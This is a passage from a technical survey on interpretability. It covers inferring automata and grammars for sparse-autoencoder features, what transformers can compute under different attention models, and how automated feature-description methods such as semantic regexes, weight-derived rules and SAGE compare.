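The rows for "()" and the empty string are equal, so the learner puts both in one class, E. Let O be the class of "(" and C the class of ")". A string from O followed by one from C is in E, which gives the rule "E becomes O C". Joining the empty string to each of the three classes gives "E becomes E E", "O becomes O E", "C becomes E C" and two similar rules. The learner also adds rules that let O become "(", C become ")" and E become the empty string. Starting from E, this grammar generates exactly the balanced strings, at every depth.

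Filling the table takes 13 membership queries on strings of at most three tokens, whereas L* would keep adding states forever. With GPT-2's full vocabulary, testing each token in the three contexts takes about 150,000 queries. But the answers do not prove that the grammar is right, because the six-state feature with a depth limit of four gives the same answers to all 13 queries. Only an equivalence query would reveal the difference.

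Some simple grammars fall outside this class. A feature that is active on palindromes (strings that read the same in both directions) over two symbols has a short grammar. But no two different strings fit all the same contexts in that language, so each placeholder in a congruential grammar could produce only one string. *Learning Structurally Reversible Context-Free Grammars from Queries and Counterexamples in Polynomial Time* uses a different restriction. If several sequences of placeholders can produce the same string, none of them may extend another. The two-rule bracket grammar violates this restriction because both S and S S can produce "()".

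### Grammars from growing automata

L* builds an endless sequence of automata for brackets, and such sequences can be used to infer grammars. Yellin and Weiss (2021) did this in *Synthesizing Context-free Grammars from Recurrent Neural Networks*. They knew of no earlier work that had done it for ordinary recurrent networks, without an added stack.

Their method compares each automaton with the next and looks for the piece L* has added. For brackets, the first useful automaton contains a path that reads "(" and then ")". The next has a second pair of brackets attached at the state between "(" and ")", and the one after that has a third pair inside the second. This suggests the rule that a pair of brackets can contain another pair. In general, if a new piece appears where the two halves of an existing piece meet, the grammar gets a rule that produces the first half, the new piece and the second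 half in that order. Yellin and Weiss proved that if a set of such rules generated the sequence of automata and none of the rules is superfluous, the algorithm recovers exactly that set.

Automata from real networks are less tidy, because the network makes mistakes and L* can add several pieces at once. The algorithm therefore ignores any piece that appears only once as an addition. To test it, Yellin and Weiss trained small LSTMs to predict the next symbol, using 10,000 samples for each of 15 languages. They counted a string as accepted if the network gave each of its symbols, and then the end of the string, more than a threshold probability. They then ran Weiss's earlier extraction method for up to 1,000 seconds per network:

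| Type of language | Correct grammars |
|---|---|
| n copies of one piece, then n of another, such as "aabb" | 4 of 4 |
| the same, with a choice between pieces such as "ab" and "cd" | 0 of 2 |
| two, three or four types of bracket | 2 of 3, the other nearly correct |
| "abcde" and "vwxyz" as brackets | 1 of 1 |
| brackets with a choice of spellings, such as "ab" or "c" | 0 of 1 |
| two types of bracket that must alternate | 1 of 1 |
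| one or two types of bracket, with the letters a, b and c anywhere | 2 of 2 |
| one type of bracket, with "d" or "abc" in between | 0 of 1 |

The choices caused problems because L* added the alternatives at different times. In one run, "ef" appeared in the seventh automaton and its alternative "gh" only in the eighth, so the algorithm could not combine the two steps into one rule. With three types of bracket, some combinations were too rare in the sequence. In the last language, the extracted automata required exactly one "d" between every pair of delimiters, and the grammar had the same error.

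The language closest to the bracket feature has one type of bracket, with other letters allowed anywhere. The algorithm found this language's grammar from nine automata, but the piece that the rules depended on appeared only twice, the minimum for it to count.

Yellin and Weiss judged each grammar by comparing it with the one that generated the training strings. They wanted it to extend to depths at which the network fails, so they did not require it to match the network at every depth. A grammar can therefore be correct by their standard and still describe the network wrongly. The feature with a depth limit of four produces the same automata as the unlimited one until L* reaches six states. From those automata, the method would infer unlimited nesting, but the feature's output on "((((()))))", which is nested five deep, would show that this is wrong.

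## Which features a transformer can compute, and how large their automata are

A feature that tracks brackets nested to unlimited depth has no finite automaton, but a small automaton can be enough if the depth is limited. A language model can contain such features only if a transformer can compute them. The theorems about what transformers can compute apply to simplified transformers, and their results differ because they simplify attention and rounding in different ways.

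In ordinary attention, which is soft, each token takes a weighted average over all the tokens it can attend to. Li and Cotterell (2025), in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models*, keep soft attention and round every number, including the attention weights, to a fixed number of bits. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct*, study unique hard attention, in which each token attends only to the token with the highest score. Yang and colleagues study soft attention that does not round its internal calculations, so it can count tokens in a text of any length.

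| Model | Attention | Precision | Languages recognised | Checking whether two networks agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rounded | soft | fixed everywhere | those of automata that never return to a state they have left | possible, using strings of up to exponential length |
| hard | one token only | fixed is enough | star-free regular languages | EXPSPACE-complete |
| counting | soft | fixed outside attention, growing with text length inside it | those of the counting language C-RASP, some of them not regular | impossible in general from two layers up |

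The star-free languages are the regular languages that can be recognized without counting in cycles. For example, the language of strings with an even number of b's is regular but not star-free. In their basic form, the three models have no positional encodings, the signals that mark each token's position in a real transformer's input.

### Soft attention with rounding

Li and Cotterell prove that the rounded model recognises exactly the languages of partially ordered automata. Such an automaton can stay in a state for any number of tokens but can never return to a state it has left.

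*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) explains this by how a transformer stores a text. Each token adds vectors that all later tokens can read but none can remove. Because of rounding, attention can only determine whether a certain kind of token has occurred at least once, at least twice and so on, up to a fixed limit. The count for each kind of token can rise to that limit but never falls.

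A temporal logic describes the same class of languages. Each of its formulas is true or false at each token. The basic formulas have the form "this token is a". Formulas can be combined with "and" and "not", and the only temporal operator, "earlier φ", is true if φ was true at some earlier token. For example, "this token is 'then', and earlier 'if'" is true at every "then" with an "if" anywhere before it.

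Li and Cotterell turn a formula into a network by giving each part of the formula one dimension of the hidden state, which is 1 at tokens where that part is true and 0 elsewhere. The input layer supplies the dimensions for "this token is a". The MLP computes "not φ" as 1 − φ, and "φ and ψ" as φ + ψ − 1 with negative values set to 0. For "earlier φ", an attention head spreads its weight evenly over the earlier tokens where φ is 1 and copies that 1 into a new dimension.

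Rounding causes a problem if φ was true very often. With a thousand matching tokens, each gets a weight of 1/1,000, and if the number format rounds this to zero, the head returns 0 although φ was true earlier. Li and Cotterell solve this with a second head. Suppose that attention can cover only one matching token before the weights vanish, and that φ is true at tokens 1, 3 and 5:

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
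|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| first head looks for an earlier φ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| φ and the first head | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| second head looks for an earlier 1 in the row above | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| either head | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first head fails from token 4 on because there are two matches. But because it fails when there are too many matches, the third row can contain only a limited number of 1s. The second head can therefore search that row reliably, and together the two heads always give the right answer.

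Li and Cotterell also trained five-layer transformers of this type on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of 41 to 500. They ran each task 15 times, with five random seeds and three learning rates. These are some of the best accuracies:

| Language | In the class? | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| begins with b | yes | 100% |
| contains an a and, anywhere later, a b | yes | 100% |
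| ends with b | no | 64.8% |
| contains a directly followed by b | no | 62.1% |
| brackets nested at most one deep | no | 87.7% |
| brackets nested at most two deep | no | 83.4% |
| an even number of b's | no | 52.1% |
| some number of a's, then equally many b's | no | 83.3% |

The transformers reached 100% on all five of the tested languages inside the class and on none of the seven outside it, while LSTMs reached 100% on all twelve. This fits the theorem, but rounding did not directly cause the failures, because the networks used 32-bit numbers, which are precise enough for attention to spread evenly over all 500 symbols. The experiment is therefore evidence about which solutions training finds, and the theorem predicted these better than the precision alone would suggest.

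### The if–then feature

The automaton for the if–then feature returns to earlier states in two ways. It moves from B to C on "then" and back to B on x, and it moves from B to A on a full stop and back to B on the next "if".

The loop between B and C is harmless. Li and Cotterell's theorem is about networks whose output is read at an extra end marker, whereas a feature's value is read at the last token. Bergsträßer and colleagues point out that this changes what a network can recognise. The rounded model cannot determine at an end marker whether the last token was an a, but at the last token it can use that token's own vector. B and C differ only in whether the last token was "then", so a feature can distinguish them using that token's vector, without storing the difference.

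The loop between A and B remains. By the time it reaches a "then", the network must have computed whether an "if" has occurred since the last full stop, and the answer can switch between yes and no any number of times. So no feature of the rounded model has exactly the if–then language on strings of every length. If full stops did not cancel an earlier "if", the automaton would never have to leave B, and the formula "this token is 'then', and earlier 'if'" would describe the feature.

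A rounded network can still match the feature on texts with a limited number of switches between A and B. It keeps separate copies of the two states, A₁, B₁, A₂, B₂ and so on, and moves to the next one at each switch. Since each switch takes at least one token, 1,024 copies are enough for GPT-2's window. However, the number of layers may limit how many switches the network can follow. Henry and colleagues build networks that detect whether a text has contained at least k alternating blocks of a's and b's, and the number of layers grows in proportion to k. Unless a much shallower construction exists, a network with a dozen layers would go wrong after a dozen or so switches. A learner that tested it only on texts of two or three sentences would find the three-state automaton and see no sign of the later failure.

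### What positional information adds

Many transformers include local attention, in which some heads see only a few preceding tokens. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Local Attention in Transformers* (Li and Cotterell, 2026) proves that adding heads that see only the previous token to ordinary heads adds exactly one operator to the logic, "φ was true at the previous token". The network can then recognise whether a string contains an *a* directly followed by a *b*.

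It can also recognise brackets nested one deep, if the text contains only brackets. A valid text is then just "()" repeated, so checking each pair of neighbouring characters is enough. It cannot recognise brackets nested two deep, because the smallest automaton for them has two different states, each reachable from the other, and a nonempty string that leads each state back to itself. The states are "nothing open" and "one open", and the string is "()".

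This pattern is very common in ordinary text, because many tokens leave the automaton's state unchanged. The if–then automaton contains it, since the single token x leaves both A and B unchanged. The automaton for brackets one deep also contains it if other tokens can appear between the brackets. Local attention is therefore not enough to compute either feature on texts of every length.

Most current models use rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which rotate the vectors that attention compares by angles proportional to their positions, so that the score depends on the distance between two tokens. *Disentangling the Expressivity of RoPE* (Jerad, Svete and colleagues, 2026) shows that the effect on what a network can compute depends on whether the rotations repeat. If they repeat after a fixed number of tokens, the network gains exactly the ability to test a token's position modulo some number,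 such as whether it is odd or even. This does not help with the if–then feature, because one can pad a text with x's until every "if" and every full stop is at the same position modulo that number.

In the usual version of RoPE, the rotations never repeat exactly. Jerad and colleagues prove only that this version lets a head look back a fixed number of tokens, and only up to a text length that depends on the precision. They trained networks with seven values of RoPE's base frequency, and none generalised to longer strings on "even length" or on repeated "ab". Compared with no positional encoding, RoPE did better at six of the seven values on a language that depends only on recent tokens, and worse at all seven on one that depends on distant tokens. Similarly, in Li and Cotterell's 2026 tests, neither RoPE nor the older sinusoidal encodings made up for missing local attention.

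GPT-2 learns a separate vector for each of its 1,024 positions. With such vectors, a formula can refer to "an a at position 7", and a long enough formula can describe any set of strings that fit in the window. The logic therefore excludes none of these sets, and only the network's size and training limit what its features can be.

### Hard attention and doubly exponential automata

A single hard-attention head can compute the if–then feature. It gives "if" and the full stop the same high score and resolves ties in favour of the most recent token. At each "then", the feature is active if the head attends to an "if". The tie-breaking rule is essential, because if each token can see only earlier ones and ties always go to the earliest token, hard attention is no more powerful than the logic with only "earlier".

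Transformers with hard attention that breaks ties in favour of the most recent token can recognise every star-free language, including balanced brackets nested up to any fixed depth. Every network of this type has a finite automaton, so L* would eventually finish if given correct counterexamples. But Bergsträßer and colleagues prove that the automaton can be doubly exponentially larger than the network, a property they call succinctness.

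Their proof uses a counter. Consider texts made of cells, each of which contains a four-bit address, one symbol and the separator "#":

0000 a # 0001 b # 0010 a # … # 1111 b #

At each separator, a head attends to the previous separator. The network checks that the second of the two addresses is one higher than the first. Each check involves only two neighbouring cells, so the network's size grows only polynomially with the number n of address bits, even though the text must contain 2^n cells.

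The second step treats these cells as one row and lets the text contain many rows. At each separator, another head attends to the most recent cell with the same address, which is the cell directly above, so the network can check each row against the previous one. If each row is a binary number with 2^n digits, the network can check that the number increases by one from row to row, starting at all zeros and ending at all ones. The shortest text that passes has 2^(2^n) rows.

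For n = 10, a row has 1,024 digits, and the text needs 2^1024 (about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸) rows. The shortest string that a finite automaton accepts has fewer tokens than the automaton has states, so an automaton for this feature needs more than 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ states. Each additional address bit squares this number, while the network grows only slightly.

The rows could also record the memory of a computer, with each row showing its contents one step after the row above. The feature is then active on some text exactly when the computer's program reaches its goal. Since the memory has 2^n cells, determining whether a feature is ever active is EXPSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with exponential memory. Exponential memory is also enough, because one can translate the network into a temporal formula of at most exponential length and check it using memory polynomial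 in its length. The problem is therefore EXPSPACE-complete, and so is checking whether two networks agree. No method can do either in general with only polynomial memory. Comparing two finite automata takes only polynomial time, so networks are harder to analyse even though they are shorter descriptions.

### Attention that can count

For transformers whose attention does not round its internal calculations, Yang and colleagues describe the features with C-RASP, a small programming language. A C-RASP program can count the tokens up to the current one where a condition holds, multiply such counts by constants, add or subtract them, and compare the result with a number. C-RASP programs define exactly the languages that these transformers recognise, and a program's depth, which is how many levels deep its counts are nested, matches the number of layers.

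Four conditions are enough for brackets nested at most four deep:

1. Up to this token, there are at least as many opening as closing brackets.
2. There are at most four more opening than closing brackets.
3. Conditions 1 and 2 have held at every token so far.
4. At this token, the two numbers are equal.

The program accepts a string if conditions 3 and 4 hold at the string's last token. It has depth two because condition 3 requires the count of tokens violating condition 1 or 2 to be zero. Deleting condition 2 gives a program for brackets nested to any depth, and the language of that program is not regular. A two-layer transformer of this type can therefore have the bracket feature that made L* run forever.

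The power to compare two counts has a price. Yang and colleagues prove that no program can determine for every two-layer network of this type whether it ever accepts a string. Their proof starts from Diophantine equations, which are polynomial equations whose solutions must be whole numbers. Yuri Matiyasevich proved that no program can decide for every such equation whether it has a solution. Yang and colleagues turn each equation into a C-RASP program that accepts a string exactly if the equation has a solution:

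1. Break the equation into small ones of the form x = c, x + y = z or x · y = z, with extra variables for intermediate results.
2. Use the number of x tokens in a string to represent the value of x. For x = c, the program checks that there are c of them. For x + y = z, it checks that the numbers of x's and y's add up to the number of z's.
3. For x · y = z, require a string that lays out the multiplication as repeated addition.
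4. Join the strings for all the small equations with a separator, and require each variable to occur equally often in every part that uses it.

The third step needs the most care because C-RASP can add counts but cannot multiply them. This step uses two extra tokens, z′ and y′. For 2 · 3 = 6, the string begins with "x x" and then repeats the block "z z y z′ z′ y′" three times, so it contains two x's, three y's and six z's.

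The program must check that every block has the right length. At each y, the number of z's minus the number of z′'s must equal the number of x's. At each y′, the numbers of z's and z′'s must be equal. Together these conditions make each group of z's as long as the group of x's, and each group of z′'s as long as the group of z's before it. Further comparisons keep the tokens in order. For example, the number of y's must always equal the number of y′'s or exceed it by one, so the two alternate.

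No program can decide whether a two-layer network ever accepts a string, so none can decide whether it is equivalent to a network that rejects every string. Equivalence is therefore undecidable. As with context-free grammars, this means that no program can compute a length at which a learner may stop testing. For one-layer networks, Chen and colleagues had already proved a computable limit on that length. For "more a's than b's", the limit is only quadratic in the largest constant that the candidate programs may contain.

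A feature built from a short equation may first activate only on a very long string. For example, the smallest solution of x² = 61y² + 1 with y above zero is x = 1,766,319,049 and y = 226,153,980. A feature built from this equation is active only on strings that represent x² as a number of tokens, so the shortest has more than 3 × 10¹⁸ tokens. Queries on shorter strings cannot distinguish it from a feature that is never active. Mathematicians have a method for finding all solutions to this type of equation, but no such method exists for Diophantine equations in general.

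### An exponential limit under fixed precision

If attention also rounds its calculations, a computable limit exists again. Yang and colleagues show that the rounded model corresponds to a fragment of C-RASP without subtraction, which can compare a count with a constant but not with another count. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) reports the same restriction for a related type of network. With floating-point numbers, such a network can test whether a text contains exactly five a's, but not whether it contains more a's than b's.

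If two networks of the rounded model differ on any string, they differ on one whose length is at most exponential in the size of the networks. Some pairs differ only on strings of exponential length. For example, a one-layer network with p-bit numbers can recognise the strings with at least 2^p a's. This feature is inactive on every shorter string, so a learner needs a string of at least 2^p tokens to distinguish it from a feature that is never active. That is 65,536 tokens if p is 16, and the number doubles with each additional bit.

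Henry and colleagues give an explicit formula for a sufficient length, again for networks without positional encodings. It is the smaller of two expressions. One contains the factor F^(d+1), where F is the number of values the number format can represent and d is the width of an attention head. With a 16-bit format and GPT-2's head width of 64, this factor alone exceeds 10³¹². The other expression depends on the number of layers and the size of the alphabet. For 12 layers and GPT-2's vocabulary, it exceeds 10⁴⁷ even if its constant, which they do not work out, is only 1. They acknowledge that their constants are too large for realistic predictions. A learner who knows this about a feature's origin therefore knows that testing can end, but only at a length no model can process.

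Their theory is more useful for guiding random testing. A partially ordered automaton never returns to a state it has left, so a longer string usually takes it further. Suppose it must make ten moves to reach a state it can never leave, and only one of the alphabet's four symbols makes each move. A random string of ten tokens has a one in 1,048,576 chance of making all ten moves, but a random string of 40 tokens does so more than half the time. At these lengths, making the test strings four times as long is far more effective than testing four times as many.

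### Which model fits a real transformer

The rounded model seems to fit deployed models, which use soft attention and fixed precision, but its limits come from texts long enough for attention weights to round to zero. Li and Cotterell's formula for this length is 1 divided by the smallest positive number in the format. In half precision, a common 16-bit format, that number is 2⁻²⁴, so attention can cover 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, tokens. In a window of 1,024 tokens, these weights therefore never round to zero.

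Within such a window, a real transformer can therefore behave like the counting model. Suppose a head attends evenly to 1,024 tokens and averages +1 for each a, −1 for each b and 0 for everything else. If the numbers of a's and b's differ, the average is at least 1/1,024 away from zero, which a 16-bit format can easily represent if the hardware computes the average with enough precision. A real transformer can also imitate hard attention. In half precision, a token whose score is about 17.4 higher than all others receives all the weight, because e^(−17.4) rounds to zero.

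Real models are weaker than the rounded model in one respect. Li and Cotterell let each token attend only to earlier tokens, but most transformers also let it attend to itself. Without positional encodings, the first two tokens of a text that starts with "b b" then have identical vectors, so the network cannot determine whether a text starts with one b or two. In tests, the best such network reached 95.8% on this task, compared with 100% when tokens could not attend to themselves. Positional encodings remove this weakness.

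The evidence on what training produces is mixed. Henry and colleagues describe C-RASP as highly predictive of which tasks transformers learn to extend to longer strings. But Li and Cotterell's networks failed on "some number of a's, then equally many b's", which C-RASP can express. Li and Cotterell note that an earlier study reported success on a similar language, and suggest that their own longer test strings explain the difference. If so, the counting model describes trained networks well at moderate lengths, and the rounded model describes them better at longer lengths. All of these networks were small, and each was trained on a single formal language, so they are weak evidence about features in a model of natural text.

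For a learner, the size of the automaton within the window matters more than whether one exists for all lengths. The two can differ greatly in either direction:

| The feature is active if … | States needed for all lengths | States needed within 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| the last token is "then", with an "if" earlier in the sentence | 3 | 3 |
| all brackets match, at any depth | no finite automaton | 514 |
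| there have been at least 65,536 a's | 65,537 | 1 |
| the text counts through all 1,024-digit binary numbers | more than 10³⁰⁸ | 1 |
| the text encodes a solution of x² = 61y² + 1 with y above zero | no finite automaton | 1 |
| the last two tokens have occurred next to each other before | more than 10⁷⁵⁶⁴ | more than 10¹⁵³ |

The features behind the most striking theorems are never active within GPT-2's window, so "never active" describes them exactly there. The last feature in the table is far more ordinary, but its automaton is enormous even within the window. If 1,022 different tokens are grouped into 511 pairs, a text can contain any selection of those pairs. Adding one of the pairs to the end of the text activates the feature exactly if the text already contained that pair. The automaton therefore needs a different state for each of the 2⁵¹¹ selections.

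A transformer can compute this feature with very few layers. One head copies the previous token to each position, and a later head looks for an earlier position with the same two tokens. Henry and colleagues build a network for a closely related task, listing which tokens have followed the current one so far. The number of layers in their network does not grow with the size of the alphabet. L* could never finish learning such a feature, even though it can be described in one sentence.

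## How current methods for describing features compare

In practice, researchers describe features with sentences, word patterns or lists of rules instead of automata. They use far fewer queries than exact identification needs, and they judge each description by its score on a sample of texts.

### The standard pipeline

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) helped to establish the usual pipeline, which has three steps.

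1. Run the model over a large corpus and keep the texts on which the feature is most active. This amounts to a membership query for every prefix in the corpus, but nobody chooses the strings with this feature in mind, and the next step uses only a handful of the answers.
2. Show between five and twenty of these texts to a language model, the explainer, which writes a description. This step makes no queries.
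3. Give the description to another language model, the evaluator, and score how well it predicts the feature's behaviour.

The explainer sees mainly positive examples, the kind of data from which, by Gold's theorem, no learner can identify all regular languages. Descriptions that are too broad are the typical result, and the scores in the third step differ in whether they can detect them:

| Score | What the evaluator does | Error it can expose | Error it tends to miss |
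|---|---|---|---|
| detection | decides which activating and random texts fit the description | too narrow | too broad |
| fuzzing | decides whether the marked tokens in a text fit the description | too narrow, or about the wrong tokens | too broad |
| clarity | writes new texts from the description, which the model then runs on | too broad | too narrow |
| simulation | predicts the activation at each token of held-out texts | wrong activation levels | anything absent from those texts |
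| faithfulness | compares the description with what the model writes when the feature is amplified or removed | wrong effect on the output | wrong about which texts activate the feature |

Suppose the explainer describes the if–then feature as "active on every 'then'". All the activating texts fit this description, so the evaluator accepts them. If 2 of 100 random texts contain a "then" without an "if", the evaluator wrongly accepts those 2 and rejects the other 98, which gives a detection score of 99%. Clarity is a better test here, because the evaluator might write "we ate and then left", on which the feature is inactive. But if the description is "active on 'then' after 'if'", with no mention of full stops, both scores could be perfect. Clarity would reveal the omission only if the evaluator wrote a text with "if" in one sentence and "then" in the next, which the description gives it no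 reason to do.

The evaluator also affects the score. An automaton gives a definite output for every string, but an English phrase needs a reader to apply it. A low score can therefore result from a bad description or from an evaluator misapplying a good one, and two evaluators may interpret the same phrase as describing different sets of strings.

A high score is also weak evidence that the feature is a meaningful unit. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared trained autoencoders with random baselines. The baselines scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, and the trained autoencoders scored 0.90.

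### Semantic regexes

Boggust and colleagues kept this pipeline and changed the language of the descriptions. Their semantic regexes imitate regular expressions, the search patterns that programmers use. There are three primitives, and the other components modify or combine them:

| Component | What it matches | Example |
|---|---|---|
| symbol | an exact string | "color" |
| lexeme | any form of a word | "color", "colors", "coloring" |
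| field | anything in a category of meaning | "red" or "blue", for the field of colours |
| context | a pattern, but only in texts about some subject | a colour in politics: "Green Party" but not "green apple" |
| sequence | one pattern directly after another | a colour, then "and", then a colour |
| alternation | either of two patterns | "and" or "or" |
| option | a pattern that may be missing | "a", perhaps a colour, then a flower: "a red rose", "a daisy" |

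Ordinary regular expressions describe exactly the regular languages. Boggust and colleagues note that semantic regexes are not a regular language, because they describe abstract concepts as well as patterns of characters. A transition table cannot determine whether a text is about politics, for example, so a language model has to classify it.

If each field were a fixed list of words and there were no contexts, every semantic regex would describe a very restricted kind of regular language. A sequence matches only adjacent pieces, and no component allows unlimited repetition, so a pattern could depend on only a limited number of tokens at the end of the text. It could not express the if–then feature, where any number of tokens can separate "if" from "then". With contexts, one could write "the symbol 'then' in the context of a conditional sentence", but the evaluator would still have to do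 the hard part, which is deciding whether the sentence is conditional.

Boggust and colleagues compared semantic regexes with two methods that produce English descriptions. They tested 100 features per layer from each of three sets of autoencoders, one for GPT-2 small and two for Gemma-2-2B, using GPT-4o-mini as both explainer and evaluator. The table gives median lengths over all three sets, and mean scores for GPT-2 and then for the smaller Gemma set. Purity measures how well the evaluator's judgements separate activating texts from random ones.

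| Description | Characters | Clarity | Detection | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, from 5 texts with a number for each token | 55 | 0.45 / 0.34 | 0.79 / 0.78 | 0.71 / 0.69 |
| English, from 20 texts with active tokens marked | 139 | 0.70 / 0.59 | 0.86 / 0.86 | 0.78 / 0.77 |
| semantic regex, from 10 texts | 41 | 0.68 / 0.57 | 0.81 / 0.79 | 0.66 / 0.58 |

The paper on semantic regexes concludes that they are on par with English descriptions. This holds for clarity, where the regexes were within the paper's margin of five percentage points of the better English method on all three sets. But their average scores for detection, fuzzing and purity were lower than that method's on every set, with a gap of 0.19 in purity on Gemma. The regex language itself may not be the cause of the lower scores, because the explainer saw twice as many texts for the better English method and had to learn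 the regex language from a short definition and a few examples.

Regexes were more consistent than English descriptions. When the explainer described the same GPT-2 feature from different samples of its activating texts, it produced identical descriptions 33.6% of the time with regexes, compared with 12.2% and 0% for the two English methods. However, many different regexes can describe the same feature, so these descriptions have no equivalent of the unique smallest automaton that every regular language has.

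Some regexes also don't determine whether a particular string matches. The language does not specify whether the symbol "fruit" also matches "Fruit", and the explainer sometimes listed both and sometimes only one. Another regex used the field "musician" for a feature that is active on famous names such as "Taylor Swift", which wrongly suggests that "guitarist" would activate it strongly.

The main advantage of this kind of pipeline is that it is cheap. Boggust and colleagues estimate that GPT-4o-mini could write a semantic regex for each of the roughly 319,000 features in their GPT-2 set for about $65 in total, once the activations are available. L* needs nearly as many membership queries as there are features in that set to learn the if–then feature alone over GPT-2's vocabulary.

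### Rules read from attention weights

Someone with access to the weights can look for rules that describe a feature without first collecting texts that activate it. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) did this for GPT-2 small in *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*. They trained a separate sparse autoencoder on the output of each attention head and studied how the head's input features determine its output features.

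Two scores, both computed from the model's weights, determine how the head affects an output feature:

- The value score of an input feature k measures how much a token with k raises or lowers the output feature when the head attends to it.
- The attention score of a pair (q, k) measures how strongly a current token with feature q attends to a token with feature k.

If both scores are high, they give a skip-gram rule in which k, followed by any number of tokens and then q, activates the output feature. One of the paper's first-layer examples is almost the same as the invented if–then feature. Its highest-scoring pair is "If" and "then", with a value score of 0.139 and an attention score of 0.132. In the three activating texts shown, "If" and "then" are always in the same sentence, so these texts do not show whether a full stop between them would matter. Running the model on one text with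 a full stop between them would show this.

An absence rule arises when a third input feature, the distractor, attracts more attention than k but has a negative value score. A head's attention weights add up to 1, so attention to the distractor reduces attention to k. Friedman and colleagues found a feature that is active on "com" after "://", as in a web address, but not if "twitter" also appears. The value score is 0.119 for "://" and −0.007 for "twitter". In a simplified case where the head attends only to "://", the output feature receives 0.119. If half the attention goes to "twitter" instead, the output feature receives only (0.119 − 0.007)/2 = 0.056, which may be too little to activate it.

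The outcome of a counting rule depends on how often tokens occur. Such a rule can arise when attention is spread over many tokens, some of which raise the output feature while others lower it. For example, one first-layer feature tends to be more active when the word "games" has appeared several times. Friedman and colleagues isolated only a few such features and did not measure how common they are.

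The autoencoder for the head's input has 24,576 features, so there are about 600 million possible pairs. For each output feature, Friedman and colleagues kept the 100 input features with the highest value scores and, for each of those, the 100 features that attend to it most. They then ranked these 10,000 pairs, either by the product of the two scores or by how much a small change in the pair's attention score affects the output feature on a set of training texts. The final description is a list of skip-gram rules, and it predicts that the feature is active if any rule matches.

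About 100 rules were enough to describe most features well, although features in later layers needed more rules, and the rules fitted them less well. But the test was lenient, because its positive examples were the texts with the highest activations and its negative examples were random texts on which the feature was inactive. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that this favours recall (the share of activating texts that the rules catch) over precision (the share of matching texts that activate the feature), since random texts rarely resemble activating ones.

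Such a list of rules can be much shorter than an automaton. If it has 100 rules, each with its own first token and its own last token, an automaton needs a state for every set of first tokens that may have occurred, which is at least 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) states.

Absence rules are common. Friedman and colleagues looked for a distractor only for each feature's highest-scoring pair. They report in one place that over a quarter of first-layer features have one, and in another that over a third do. They also report that most skip-gram features have one overall. Between 5% and 25% of the texts that match a feature's skip-gram pattern also contain the distractor, and the feature is less active on those texts on average. To check that the distractor was the cause, they added one to four copies of a distracting token before texts that activate first-layer features. The activation fell further with each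 copy.

Friedman and colleagues stress that absence and counting rules are hard to discover from activating examples. Selecting the texts with the highest activations removes the evidence for an absence rule. A text in which "twitter" has suppressed the web-address feature will not be among them, so the explainer describes the feature as active on web addresses. With a counting rule, the explainer is given several texts that mention games repeatedly and may conclude that the feature is about games. No number of further activating texts would refute either description. The weights, by contrast, suggest exactly which token to add in the next query.

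Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, also start from the weights. They compare a feature's encoder vector with the model's vector for each token to predict which tokens should activate the feature. In Llama-3.1-8B, this gives a coherent group of tokens for many features in the first layers, but for almost none after the first third of the network, because later features depend on context that a list of single tokens cannot capture. Liu and Deng also removed features one at a time and confirmed that many affect the output tokens their weights predict, but this does not test the predictions about which inputs activate them.

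Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, train a language model to describe a feature when they add that feature's direction to the model's internal state. Their largest version agreed with reference descriptions for 56.1% of a set of well-described features from an early layer, and for 24.5% of those from a late layer. As Meng and colleagues note, agreement does not establish that a description is correct, because the reference descriptions come from texts that activate the feature.

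### Agents that choose their own texts

Other researchers let language models test descriptions by writing new texts, which makes the process more like L*. In *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5 proposes four explanations based on the ten texts that activate a feature most strongly. For each explanation, it writes a text that should activate the feature if the explanation is right. After seeing the measured activation, it accepts, rejects or refines the explanation, or keeps it and tries another text. A final step combines the accepted explanations, since a feature may respond to several unrelated patterns.

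Han and colleagues compared SAGE with descriptions from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes features with their activating texts. GPT-5 wrote the descriptions for both methods. They sampled ten features from each of four layers in three models, which makes 120 features. Generative accuracy is the share of newly written sentences that reach at least half of the feature's highest known activation. Predictive accuracy is the correlation between predicted and real activations on held-out texts. Averaged over the twelve layers, the results were:

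| Method | Generative accuracy | Predictive accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia | 0.30 | 0.64 |
| SAGE | 0.59 | 0.71 |

The improvement is much larger on the score that penalises broad descriptions, as expected if the chosen texts mainly expose over-generalisation. For example, Neuronpedia described a feature in Qwen3-4b as active on English contractions with "n't". SAGE tested "won't" and "don't", found no activation, and narrowed the description to "can't". Another feature in the same model is active on "Darmstadt", "hamstring" and "Armstrong" but not on "Amsterdam" or "hamster", a set few people would guess from a general idea of what language models represent.

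Even with SAGE, about 40% of the sentences written to activate a feature missed the threshold, and in one layer of Qwen3-4b 77% did. SAGE also accepts explanations on little evidence. Its instructions specify at least two or three tests of each explanation, and it stops after three rounds of review. An explanation that is wrong on a fifth of the texts it covers would pass three independent tests about half the time. In L*, every counterexample is guaranteed to bring the learner closer to the right automaton. SAGE has no such guarantee, because a language model can introduce a new error when it rewrites an English description to fix another.

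In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) address the lack of difficult negative examples by searching for sentences that resemble the activating ones but do not activate the feature. They use these sentences to refute descriptions that are too broad. They also split each description into components and refine it step by step in a tree of alternatives.

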